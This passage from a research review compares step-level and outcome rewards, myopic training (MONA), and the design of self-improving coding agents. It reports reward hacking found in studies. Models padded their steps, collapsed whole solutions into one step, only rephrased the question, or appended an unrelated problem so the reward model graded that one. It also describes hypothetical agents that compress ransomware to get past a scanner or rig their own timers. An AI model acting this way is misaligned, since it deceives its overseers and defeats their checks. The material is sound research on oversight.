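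The language-model tasks were also very short. In a two-step task, MONA had to use the overseer's forecast to replace only one link between a later reward and an earlier action, and the agent still learned from the measured result of its final step. In a task with 100 steps, forecasts would have to replace 99 such links. There seems to be no published test of MONA on language-model agents doing tasks that long.

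To measure lost discovery, an experiment would need a final measure that the agents couldn't corrupt and an overseer who underrated a useful step by honest mistake. For example, two agents could try to speed up the same slow programs, with a tamper-proof timer measuring the results. One would learn from the measured speed, and the other from the approval of an overseer who had never used a profiler. If only the first agent learned to build profilers, the difference in final speed would show how much speed was lost because of the overseer's mistake. If neither did, the first agent's freedom to explore would have given it no advantage on that task.

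Farquhar and colleagues came closest to such a test in an environment that they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit price for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and what it paid. Each agent was guaranteed the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could earn more by taking turns letting the other win for as little as a penny. This strategy, which would be collusion in a real auction, involves a detour because losing on purpose earns nothing at the time and pays off only in later auctions.

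Under MONA, which treated each auction separately, the agents bid up to their limits, as Farquhar and colleagues had predicted. The researchers had expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to discover turn-taking, because that training counted the rewards from the whole series of auctions. Those agents did often try this cooperative detour, and their rewards rose sharply when both bid low, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues think the likely cause was the difficulty of training two agents at once over much longer episodes.

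## Does scoring each reasoning step discourage language models from backtracking?

Language models often backtrack when they reason in writing, dropping a line of argument and returning to an earlier point to try something else. Backtracking is a small detour, because the abandoned steps look like wasted work to a reader. Whether step scores discourage it depends on what the scores measure. Most step scores come from process reward models, some of which rate whether a step is correct and others whether it makes progress.

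### Correct steps and steps that make progress

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Before adding them, it tries the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15. The method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but listing the numbers gives only 7, because the method counts 15 twice. The model then corrects for the double counting by subtracting the 6 multiples of 15 from 33 + 20 = 53, and gets the right answer, 47.

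A correctness model is trained on labels that mark each step as correct up to the first error. The test on the numbers from 1 to 15 contains no error, so it passes, even though it counts nothing between 16 and 100. A progress model is trained, as in Math-Shepherd, on how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. The small test is correct, but it scores well with this model only if it makes those continuations more likely to succeed.

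Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the same name for both. Correctness labels don't forecast a step's usefulness, so they, like labels based on continuations, are not quite approval.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that developers should reward steps for progress toward an answer, because a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. The conventional view was that step rewards should measure whether a step is mathematically correct or relevant.

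### Labels that stop at the first error

Now suppose the model skips the small test, writes that the answer is 53, and then corrects its double counting to get 47. Labels that stop at the first error count the 53 as a mistake and give no credit for the correction.

The convention has a sensible origin, because it is unclear whether a step that follows validly from a false statement should count as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labeling the whole solution so far instead of the individual step. Once a solution contains an error, it still contains that error after every later step, so the corrected answer gets the same label as the mistake.

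This mattered less when models rarely recovered from mistakes. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators marked only the first faulty step, concluded that outcome feedback produces correct answers with fewer labels, but that step feedback helps when the reasoning also has to be sound. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale, using 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Researchers mostly used the resulting reward models to choose among finished solutions, which doesn't train the model that wrote them.

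Later models often correct themselves. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing process reward models judge solutions that contain such corrections. They collected two sets of solutions, all of which reached the right answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. Solutions in one set had no errors along the way, and those in the other contained errors that the model had later corrected.

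| Process reward model | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

If a developer used Math-Shepherd's scores to reward a model during training, nearly three in four self-corrected solutions would go unrewarded. The first-error convention can't fully explain this, because Math-Shepherd's labels come from sampled continuations. Yang and colleagues point to a more general mismatch between the solutions the reward models were trained on and the longer, self-correcting ones they now score.

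They fixed this by changing the labels. A step that builds on an earlier mistake still counts as wrong, but one that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. They had a language model apply these rules and trained a reward model on 1.7 million examples. On a test of individual steps, the reward model achieved an F1 score (which falls with both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing model. When it picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test, 81.6 percent of its picks were right, compared with 77.8 percent for the runner-up. When it chose each next step during the reasoning, the gain was smaller, with 75.0 percent right compared with 74.0 percent. So the bias against self-correction comes at least partly from the training data, and developers can reduce it.

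Some researchers want reward models to mark a step as wrong even if the model later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats credit for such steps as noise in labels based on continuations. If a continuation reaches the right answer only by revising an earlier step, the method counts it as a failure when labeling that step. This makes sense for a reward model that is supposed to find errors. But if the wrong step was a guess that the model needed to test and reject, the method removes the evidence that it was useful.

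### Scoring the start and end of a detour

Setlur and colleagues define progress as the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose the developers sample eight continuations before a detour, eight after it begins and eight after it ends:

| Point in the solution | Continuations that succeed | Score of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the detour | 4 of 8 | |
| After the detour begins | 2 of 8 | −0.25 |
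| After the detour ends | 7 of 8 | +0.625 |

Training that adds up the scores rewards this detour with a total of +0.375. The low point in the middle cancels out, as in potential-based shaping. Myopic training gives the beginning of the detour −0.25, so the model learns not to start it and rarely earns the later +0.625.

Outcome-based training may not favor the detour at first either. Setlur and colleagues point out that training a model on its own current progress scores produces the same updates as training it on outcomes alone. In the example, attempts that begin the detour succeed 2 times in 8, less often than attempts in general. A finished detour succeeds 7 times in 8, so if an unfinished one always fails, the model must be finishing the detour 2 times in 7 (2/7 × 7/8 = 2/8). Outcome-based training makes the model less likely to begin the detour but more likely to finish it once it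 has begun. If the model comes to finish it more than 4 times in 7, beginning the detour gives better odds than the original 4 in 8, and training starts to encourage it.

It therefore matters whether developers update the progress model as the language model improves. Without updates, the progress model would keep giving the first step −0.25 even after the language model had learned to finish the detour every time, whereas outcomes would reflect the improvement immediately.

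The score also depends on which model finishes the solutions. A stronger model might complete the detour easily, so its chance of success would hardly fall at the start. If the model makes four attempts from each point and succeeds when any of them is right, its chances at the three points are 94, 68 and almost 100 percent, so the start of the detour still loses about 0.25. With 32 attempts, all three chances are above 99.9 percent and the start loses almost nothing. But a useless step would lose almost nothing either, so the scores would no longer guide the model. Setlur and colleagues found this in practice when they used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, with four attempts working better than either 2 or 32.

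Small samples also cause errors. With eight continuations at each point, a fall from four successes to two could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues used two models to finish the same 1,000 solutions from every step, eight times each, and label the steps by the results. The two sets of labels agreed for only 79 percent of steps, and they agreed less often for longer solutions. Some developers avoid relying on small differences by labeling a step correct if even one continuation succeeds. This rule would approve the start of the detour, since two continuations succeeded, but it would also approve many unproductive steps.

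### Backtracking without step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping process reward models, but it doesn't claim that step scores suppress detours. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, an intermediate step is hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, learned reward models invite reward hacking, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The developers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

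DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to backtrack without step scores. As training went on, it wrote longer solutions and increasingly checked its work and explored alternatives. At one stage, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its steps. Outcome rewards can evidently encourage backtracking, but the developers reported no matching run with step scores.

A theoretical result suggests one way that supervision could fail to teach backtracking. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) represents reasoning as a search for a path through a network of points. A model trained to imitate only the shortest solutions has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, so its search can take exponentially longer. Outcome-based training lets the model take wrong turns itself, so it can learn to return from them efficiently. The paper compares outcome-based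 training with imitation rather than approval, but a reward that requires every step to match a reference solution would similarly fail to teach recovery from wrong turns.

Discouraging backtracking may do little harm if backtracking rarely corrects a wrong answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning that leads to a model's first candidate answer from the reflection that follows. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy mainly because the first answers were more often right, not because the model corrected more errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that an error in the first step can badly damage later reasoning, even in models that can correct themselves. Using a reward model to discard weak first steps cut the computation needed to generate answers by up to 70 percent without reducing accuracy. Scoring steps can therefore save computation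 by ending bad approaches early. However, both results concern mathematics problems, where a model can often reach the answer without a detour.

### Accuracy under step and outcome rewards

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) compared step and outcome rewards in a very small language model solving grade-school math problems. The model had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The paper also tested three mixtures of the two rewards.

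| Weight on step reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Departure from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 10% | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

The step reward produced more correct answers, but the reasoning was longer and less often valid. Validity and length were measured on only 45 problems. These measurements contradict the abstract, which describes the reasoning under step rewards alone as more valid and closer to the reference length. Only the 90 percent mixture did better than outcome rewards on both validity and closeness to the reference length.

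This is good evidence that step rewards can help a weak model that gets few answers right by itself. We can learn little about detours from it, because the reference solution already contains a route to the answer. A model that wrote four matching calculations and two exploratory ones would get a reward of 4/6 instead of 1, even if the exploration had helped. The last calculation in a reference solution also usually gives the answer, so the step reward partly measures the outcome.

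Rahman and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems. One version learned from a reward model that checked every step in writing before giving a verdict on the whole solution. It solved an average of 47.4 percent of problems across six tests, compared with 43.9 percent for a version rewarded for matching the known answers. The gain did not come from rewarding steps individually. The reward model used its step judgments to reach a final yes-or-no verdict, and only that verdict served as the reward, applied equally to every step.

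Rahman and colleagues tried four methods, and the one that based 40 percent of the reward on the share of correct steps performed worst. Their best method reached 44.0 percent on three of the tests, compared with 41.1 percent when the reward depended only on the verdict on the final answer. It used step judgments to cancel penalties for correct steps in failed solutions and rewards for incorrect steps in successful ones. A model that backtracked and reached the right answer therefore got no reward for the wrong turn, but could still get full credit for the correction.

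Gadetsky and colleagues trained one process reward model on human labels marking the first error and another without any labels. Agents trained with the first quickly learned to exploit it. The second was harder to exploit, though not immune, and it improved a small math model's accuracy by 4 percent compared with training on known answers. Supervision that looks more accurate does not always provide a better training signal, because training pushes the agent toward outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

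Setlur and colleagues combined progress scores with outcome rewards. Compared with outcome rewards alone, this raised accuracy by more than 7 percent and made the agent about six times as efficient at learning from its training examples. Each progress score reinforced only the step that earned it, but the outcome reward also applied to earlier steps. The agent could therefore keep taking a detour that often led to the right answer, even if the detour's first step scored low.

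Several methods use first-error labels only on failed attempts, which avoids punishing successful backtracking. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88 percent contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34 percent of the solution. Their method gives this opening a partial reward when the answer is wrong, and gives correct answers full reward regardless of how many wrong turns preceded them. It outperformed outcome rewards on the first attempt and over many attempts.

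As a preliminary test, they took 30 competition problems and had a model continue from the correct openings of its own failed solutions. The model solved eight problems that it had failed in all 32 of its original attempts. This suggests that outcome-based training discards useful work, but some of the eight successes may have come from the extra attempts. The model got 32 more attempts from each opening, or up to 1,024 per problem.

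In *Recycling Failures*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also keep the correct opening but have a stronger model rewrite everything after the first error. This raised their measure of the variety in the agent's solutions by 13.5 percent compared with ordinary outcome-based training. They consider adding raw step scores to the reward ineffective. The stronger model's help may account for much of the gain, but the result shows that feedback on steps can preserve variety.

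These experiments mostly measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model has stopped backtracking. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with first-error labels and the other with outcomes, and count how often each abandons an approach and then solves the problem.

### Padding the work or hiding it in one step

Step rewards can also produce too many steps. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the share of correct steps, their model learned to split simple operations into many trivial ones. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with basic addition spread over several calculations. If a 10-step solution has one wrong step, 90 percent of its steps are correct. Splitting the nine correct steps into 19 raises that share to 95 percent without improving the solution.

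Another reward formula had the opposite effect. It divided the reward for steps by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting its entire solution into a single step, which earned a perfect score if the reward model accepted it.

Setlur and colleagues saw an extreme version of padding when they scored each step by a strong model's chance of solving the problem from there. The strong model could solve the problem from almost any step, so restating the question scored as well as making progress on it. The agent they trained ended up only rephrasing the question.

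In all of these cases, the model learned to satisfy the formula instead of exploring. An obvious remedy for padding is to penalize extra steps, as Palandye and colleagues did, but this also penalizes useful detours. Developers would need to distinguish a long solution that tests several ideas from one that spreads a single addition over five lines, which they can't do by counting steps.

Dropping step scores doesn't eliminate reward hacking. Without strict format rules, Rahman and colleagues' model learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem it could already solve, even when the reward was based only on the whole answer. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero.

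### Outcome rewards narrow the search too

A model trained on step scores might try fewer approaches than it did before training. To attribute this to the step scores, developers would have to show that outcome-based training does not have the same effect, and there is good evidence that it often does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on automatically checked answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and with k in the hundreds it shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

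The trained models solved more problems than the original models when allowed only a few attempts at each. With more attempts, the original models overtook them on all of the mathematics tests. On one test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after it when allowed 128 attempts. Training had made the model more likely to use approaches that already worked and less likely to try others, including some that were the only way to solve certain problems.

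Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25. The original models' long solutions to harder competition problems already contained reflection. Outcome-based training may therefore have made backtracking more common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero rather than introduced it.

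The trained model is still better for most users, who want a correct answer on the first attempt. The narrowing matters more in research, where one success in hundreds of attempts may be worth having.

Later work partly supports Yue and colleagues. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary outcome-based training lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 percentage points on average. They also cite more optimistic studies, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training enabled a model to solve problems it previously could not.

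Cai and colleagues then added guidance in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with ordinary outcome-based training. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, and accuracy on the first attempt also rose. With a little outside knowledge, the models could solve problems that they had not been able to solve through their own exploration.

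Setlur and colleagues also found that scoring the steps widened the range of problems their model could solve. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, their outcome-trained model did worse than the starting model. The version that also received progress scores did better than the outcome-trained model at every number of attempts they tested, up to 128, and solved substantially more of the problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts.

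## Do self-improving agents go further when selection is not tied to the latest score?

Developers can also improve an agent without training its model. The agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, is software, so a coding agent can rewrite its own. After the agent writes a change, the modified copy is scored on programming tasks with automatic tests. A selection program then picks which copy will write the next change. It can always pick the latest copy, always pick the one with the highest score so far, or keep an archive of earlier copies and sometimes pick a weaker one. The choice matters because a change that lowers the score may still lead to better copies later.

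In all the systems below, agents are scored on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and no person approves the changes. Most of the experiments compare greedy and patient ways of using the scores. They test whether a measure of progress misleads a search in work that resembles real software engineering, but they don't compare agents with and without oversight.

### The latest copy, the best copy or any copy

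The theoretical Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests. Its first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. To produce a new version, an agent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a feature and adds it to a copy of its code. An archive keeps every version that can still edit code. The program picks each parent at random from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring, but any of them can be picked.

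They ran the system for 80 changes on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three reduced versions:

| Version | Who writes the next change | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | The latest working copy | 23.0% | 14.0% |
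| Greedy | The copy with the highest score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | The starting agent, every time | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | Any copy, favoring high scores and few offspring | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive cannot return to earlier agents, so one bad change weakens the agent that has to write all the later ones. This version made almost no progress. The greedy version can go back, but only to the top scorer, so its gap from the full system measures the benefit of allowing weaker copies to be selected. The version without self-improvement keeps the archive, but improved agents never write the changes. Its lower scores suggest that better coding agents also write better changes to themselves.

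Building on the highest-scoring agent helped more than also allowing weaker ones to be built on. On SWE-bench Verified, building on the best agent instead of the latest added 16.7 points, and allowing weaker ones added another 10.3. On Polyglot, the gains were 16 and 8 points. The full system, which allowed weaker agents, still favored high scorers.

The final SWE-bench agent's ancestry includes two detours. At the 4th and 56th changes, the new copy scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A greedy program would not have built on either copy. However, the model's answers, and therefore the scores, vary between attempts, so either copy may have been better than its score suggested. If so, the archive compensated for a noisy measurement, which is useful but different from allowing a change that actually makes an agent worse for a while.

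Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That makes the full system's result fairly reliable, but we don't know how much the greedy version would vary from run to run. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, which helps explain why so few runs were repeated.

### Paper reviews and robot rewards

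Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran every method five times and added tasks outside programming. Each agent has one part that does the task and another that writes changes, including changes to itself. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced on rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

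The table gives median test scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| No self-improvement | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The gap in paper-review scores overstates the difference in ability. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, regardless of how well it judged the papers. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 could come from fixing the format. At least three of the five runs without an archive ended at zero, which suggests that they never fixed the format or later broke it again. The robot scores are better evidence of a difference in ability.

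Both differences between the full system and the version without an archive were statistically significant. But the version without an archive again built on its latest copy, good or bad, and the main comparison had no version that always built on the best one. The results therefore suggest that being able to return to earlier work helps, though they don't show whether building on weaker copies does.

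In a later experiment, the same researchers chose an agent to transfer to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They based the choice on how much an agent's descendants had improved on it, rather than on its own score, and gave less credit for improvements that took many generations.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An earlier system, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), had already chosen parents by pooling each agent's test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 4 and 3, while agent B solves 4 and its two children solve 6 and 7. A is the better parent on its own score, but B looks more promising when the children are included, because B's family has solved 17 of 30 tasks and A's has solved 12.

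To test this idea, Wang and colleagues waited until each search had finished and found the best score among every agent's descendants. They then checked how well that score correlated with the number the search had used to choose parents. Besides their own system and the Darwin Gödel Machine, they tested SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. The correlations below give more weight to agents with more test results:

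| System | Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled family results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score predicted its descendants' success only weakly. The correlations of 0.29 and 0.44 account for about 8 and 19 percent of the variation. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the pooled results, so the family measure did not include the result it was meant to predict. The family measure's advantage on SWE-bench Verified is less certain than the table suggests, because its correlation falls to 0.51 when every agent counts equally, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

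An agent's own score is like an immediate reward, while its descendants' success is closer to the value that approval is supposed to estimate. These correlations are therefore evidence against scoring changes by their immediate effect, but not against approval from an overseer with good foresight. The family measure relies on hindsight, however, and a new agent has no descendants. The program can judge such an agent only by the agent's own results, while an overseer would have to forecast what its descendants might achieve. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their measure is enough to choose changes as the Gödel machine would. Like Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about perfect approval, this result describes what perfect foresight would achieve but doesn't show how to get it.

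Better prediction led to only slightly better agents. After 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 percent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3 percent). Wang and colleagues give one result per method. The gain in computing time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, partly because it could write and test changes in parallel.

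### When the top score wins

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best case for simply keeping the top scorer. Its system, ELITE, improves an agent without running benchmark tasks along the way. In each of ten rounds, the agent proposes seven changes and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. A language model then reads the modified programs and writes a new version that combines the compatible changes.

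For comparison, they built a version that tested the seven copies on 30 benchmark tasks in each round and kept the highest scorer. In another version, a language model read the copies and picked one without seeing any scores. They also ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from the same starting agent. The systems that used scores took them from SWE-bench Pro, which makes it the target benchmark. The other two benchmarks tested whether the improvements carried over:

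| Method | Runs | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 3 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keep the top scorer | 1 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Model picks one copy | 1 | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 3 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 3 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

Keeping the top scorer gave the best result on the target benchmark, ahead of every individual run of ELITE and the two archive systems. The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had the opposite result. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because testing seven copies on 30 tasks takes 210 attempts per round, or up to 2,100 over ten rounds, while each archive system used about 800 in total. Having seven alternatives in every round may also have reduced the need to return to weaker copies later. This single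 run shows that greedy selection can do very well, but not that it usually beats an archive.

On the other two benchmarks, the top-scorer method did worse than ELITE, and on Polyglot it finished one task below the starting agent. This may not be due to selecting by score, because ELITE also combines several changes, while the top-scorer method keeps only those from one copy. Comparing the top-scorer method with the version in which a model picks one copy isolates the effect of using scores. The top-scorer method solved five more of the 60 target tasks, one more of the 50 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and one fewer of the 50 on Polyglot. Using scores therefore helped a lot on the target tasks but made almost no difference on the other benchmarks, where ELITE's advantage may come mostly from combining changes.

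Archives also did not make improvements carry over to other benchmarks. Over three runs, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the target benchmark and lost about a point on each of the others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine did only slightly better, and its lead on the target benchmark was equivalent to one task. In the 2025 experiments, however, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, up from the starting agent's 14.2 percent. That starting agent was weaker and may have had more general faults to fix.

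### Choosing a change before testing it

The version of ELITE in which a model picks one copy is the closest of these experiments to approval, because the model judges each change by reading it, before anyone has measured its effect. The model's choices added little, since a version that made only one change per round, and so had nothing to choose from, solved 81.7 percent of the target tasks, one task fewer than the version with a choice. Another version, in which a model compared the copies in pairs, reached 85.0 percent on the target tasks but only 46.0 percent on Polyglot, far below the starting agent. These are single runs, but they fit the earlier evidence that language models are unreliable judges of unfamiliar research.

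Much simpler checks made a large difference. ELITE rejects a modified copy if, for example, its code won't compile, its tools won't load or it changes files it isn't allowed to touch. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the average score on the target over three runs fell to 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting agent's. The checks can veto a change but don't estimate how useful it is. In one run they rejected 7 of 48 modified copies, six of them wrongly. Losing a few sound changes did much less harm than letting the broken ones through.

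Some systems combine a judge with benchmark tests. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer provides an extra signal on each Polyglot task before the full test. The reviewer evolves along with the coding agent, and a benchmark still measures the result.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, put the judgment earlier, while the agent can still revise its change. They added a forecaster to the Hyperagents system. Before any testing, a language model reads the proposed change and predicts how the modified agent will do on each task. If the predicted overall score is below the parent's actual score, the agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise. They ran each method five times for 40 changes and measured how well the new agents did on ten programming tasks:

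| Method | Average success of new agents | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 17.0% | 49 million |
| Revise every change, no forecast | 29.25% | 139 million |
| Revise only after a poor forecast | 29.5% | 170 million |
| Revise every change, with forecast | 36.5% | 208 million |

Most of the improvement from 17.0 to 29.5 percent could have come from revision alone, since revising every change without a forecast did almost as well. The fairest test of the forecasts compares the two methods that revised every change, and forecasts added about 7 points in that comparison. The evidence is weaker on the study's main measure, which is the best score found so far, averaged over the whole run. Revising only after a poor forecast beat revising without forecasts by 4.4 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −6.5 to 9.3, so the true difference could be zero.

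Every five changes, the agent could also rewrite the forecaster's code and instructions using past predictions and results. The program adopted the new version only if it predicted later results better. In selected runs, the final forecaster's error was 8.7 to 24.4 percent lower than the first one's, depending on the task. Measured results thus improved the forecaster, as they had improved the model that Wen and colleagues trained on past experiments.

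In one case, an agent's edit left text outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The forecaster gave an 88 percent chance that the agent would fail to finish its tasks. The agent repaired the error, and the new version solved 11 tasks. A forecast like this helps catch plain mistakes, which are easier to recognize than promising detours.

The revision rule could be harmful for real detours. It calls for a revision whenever the next score is likely to fall below the parent's. Scores fell this way at both dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage, so an accurate forecaster would have flagged both changes. The forecaster predicts only the next score, not what later agents might build on the change. The damage is limited because the agent can keep its change unrevised, and the program tests the new agent whatever the forecast. Xie and colleagues suggest that a future forecaster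 could look for sequences of changes whose early steps bring little immediate gain but make larger improvements possible later.

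## Can an overseer allow detours without rewarding undesired strategies?

An overseer who can't see the point of a step doesn't have to penalize it. The overseer could forbid only unacceptable steps, wait to judge a larger piece of work, get a better forecast of where the step will lead, or reward exploration directly. Each of these lets an agent take detours that plain approval would discourage. Most also let the agent earn reward for things nobody understands, and plain approval protects against reward hacking by preventing that.

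### Forbidding steps instead of grading them

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley added a veto to novelty search. In their version, minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate gets its full novelty score if it meets a minimum standard of behavior set by the designer, and zero otherwise. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than ordinary novelty search or search by fitness.

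A minimum standard would suit the maze that had lost two of its outer walls, where robots could keep scoring as novel by exploring the empty space outside. If only robots that ended up inside the maze could reproduce, leaving it would score nothing, while a long detour inside would score as well as any other new behavior. But the choice of standard matters. Gomes and colleagues saw little overall benefit from requiring a minimum fitness, perhaps because this brings back the misleading measure. A robot far from the goal can fail such a test even if it is on the right path. Some early candidates must also be able to meet the standard, because a search can't select among candidates that all score zero.

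An agent can't learn to be useful from a veto alone, because a veto doesn't distinguish between acceptable steps. Novelty search selects for novelty, but an agent under a veto would usually learn which steps are useful from measured results. It could learn to build a profiler even if its overseer had never heard of one. It could also learn something like Move 37, since no rule of Go forbids the move.

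But a veto works only against harms that the overseer can recognize even when they are disguised, and outcome-based training will also find harmful strategies that get past it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and stumbles on sending ransomware by email. A simple scanner of outgoing code would catch this. But if training penalizes the agent whenever the scanner catches it, and still rewards profit, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it would have no reason to do so, because compressed code looks no better to the overseer than uncompressed code, even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

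### Judging only the finished proposal

An overseer could also judge less often. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes "process-based" systems, which learn from human approval of their plans and rarely or never from the results. He illustrates a related aim, legibility, with a request for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available. One system might produce obscure code and detailed instructions for factory workers, which people would have to try to find out whether they worked. A more legible system would explain the engineering principles well enough for a team of people to design the panel themselves.

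The overseer doesn't have to understand the system's private thinking. In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, the system can't contact people or send data to the internet while it thinks, though it may use a stored copy of the internet. The overseer scores only the action the system then proposes, such as an email or a command to a server, and training adjusts only what the system did since its previous action. The system could think for five hours in ways that nobody can follow, and the method would still work as intended.

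This protects any detour that fits inside the thinking period. If the isolated computer can run the slow program, the agent can build its profiler, find the wasteful loop and test a repair before the overseer judges anything. The overseer then sees one proposed edit with measurements, and approving the edit reinforces the tool-building that led to it. The design doesn't help with detours that need the outside world. To ask the bolt supplier about tempering, the agent has to send an email, which the overseer has to judge in advance.

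A long thinking period can also contain a complete reward hack. The agent could rig its timer and then propose an edit with misleadingly good measurements, all within a single step. Myopic training offers no protection inside a step, so the overseer would have to notice the trick. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. This may allow long steps for a weak agent, but they say the limit could be severe for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows where it would lie.

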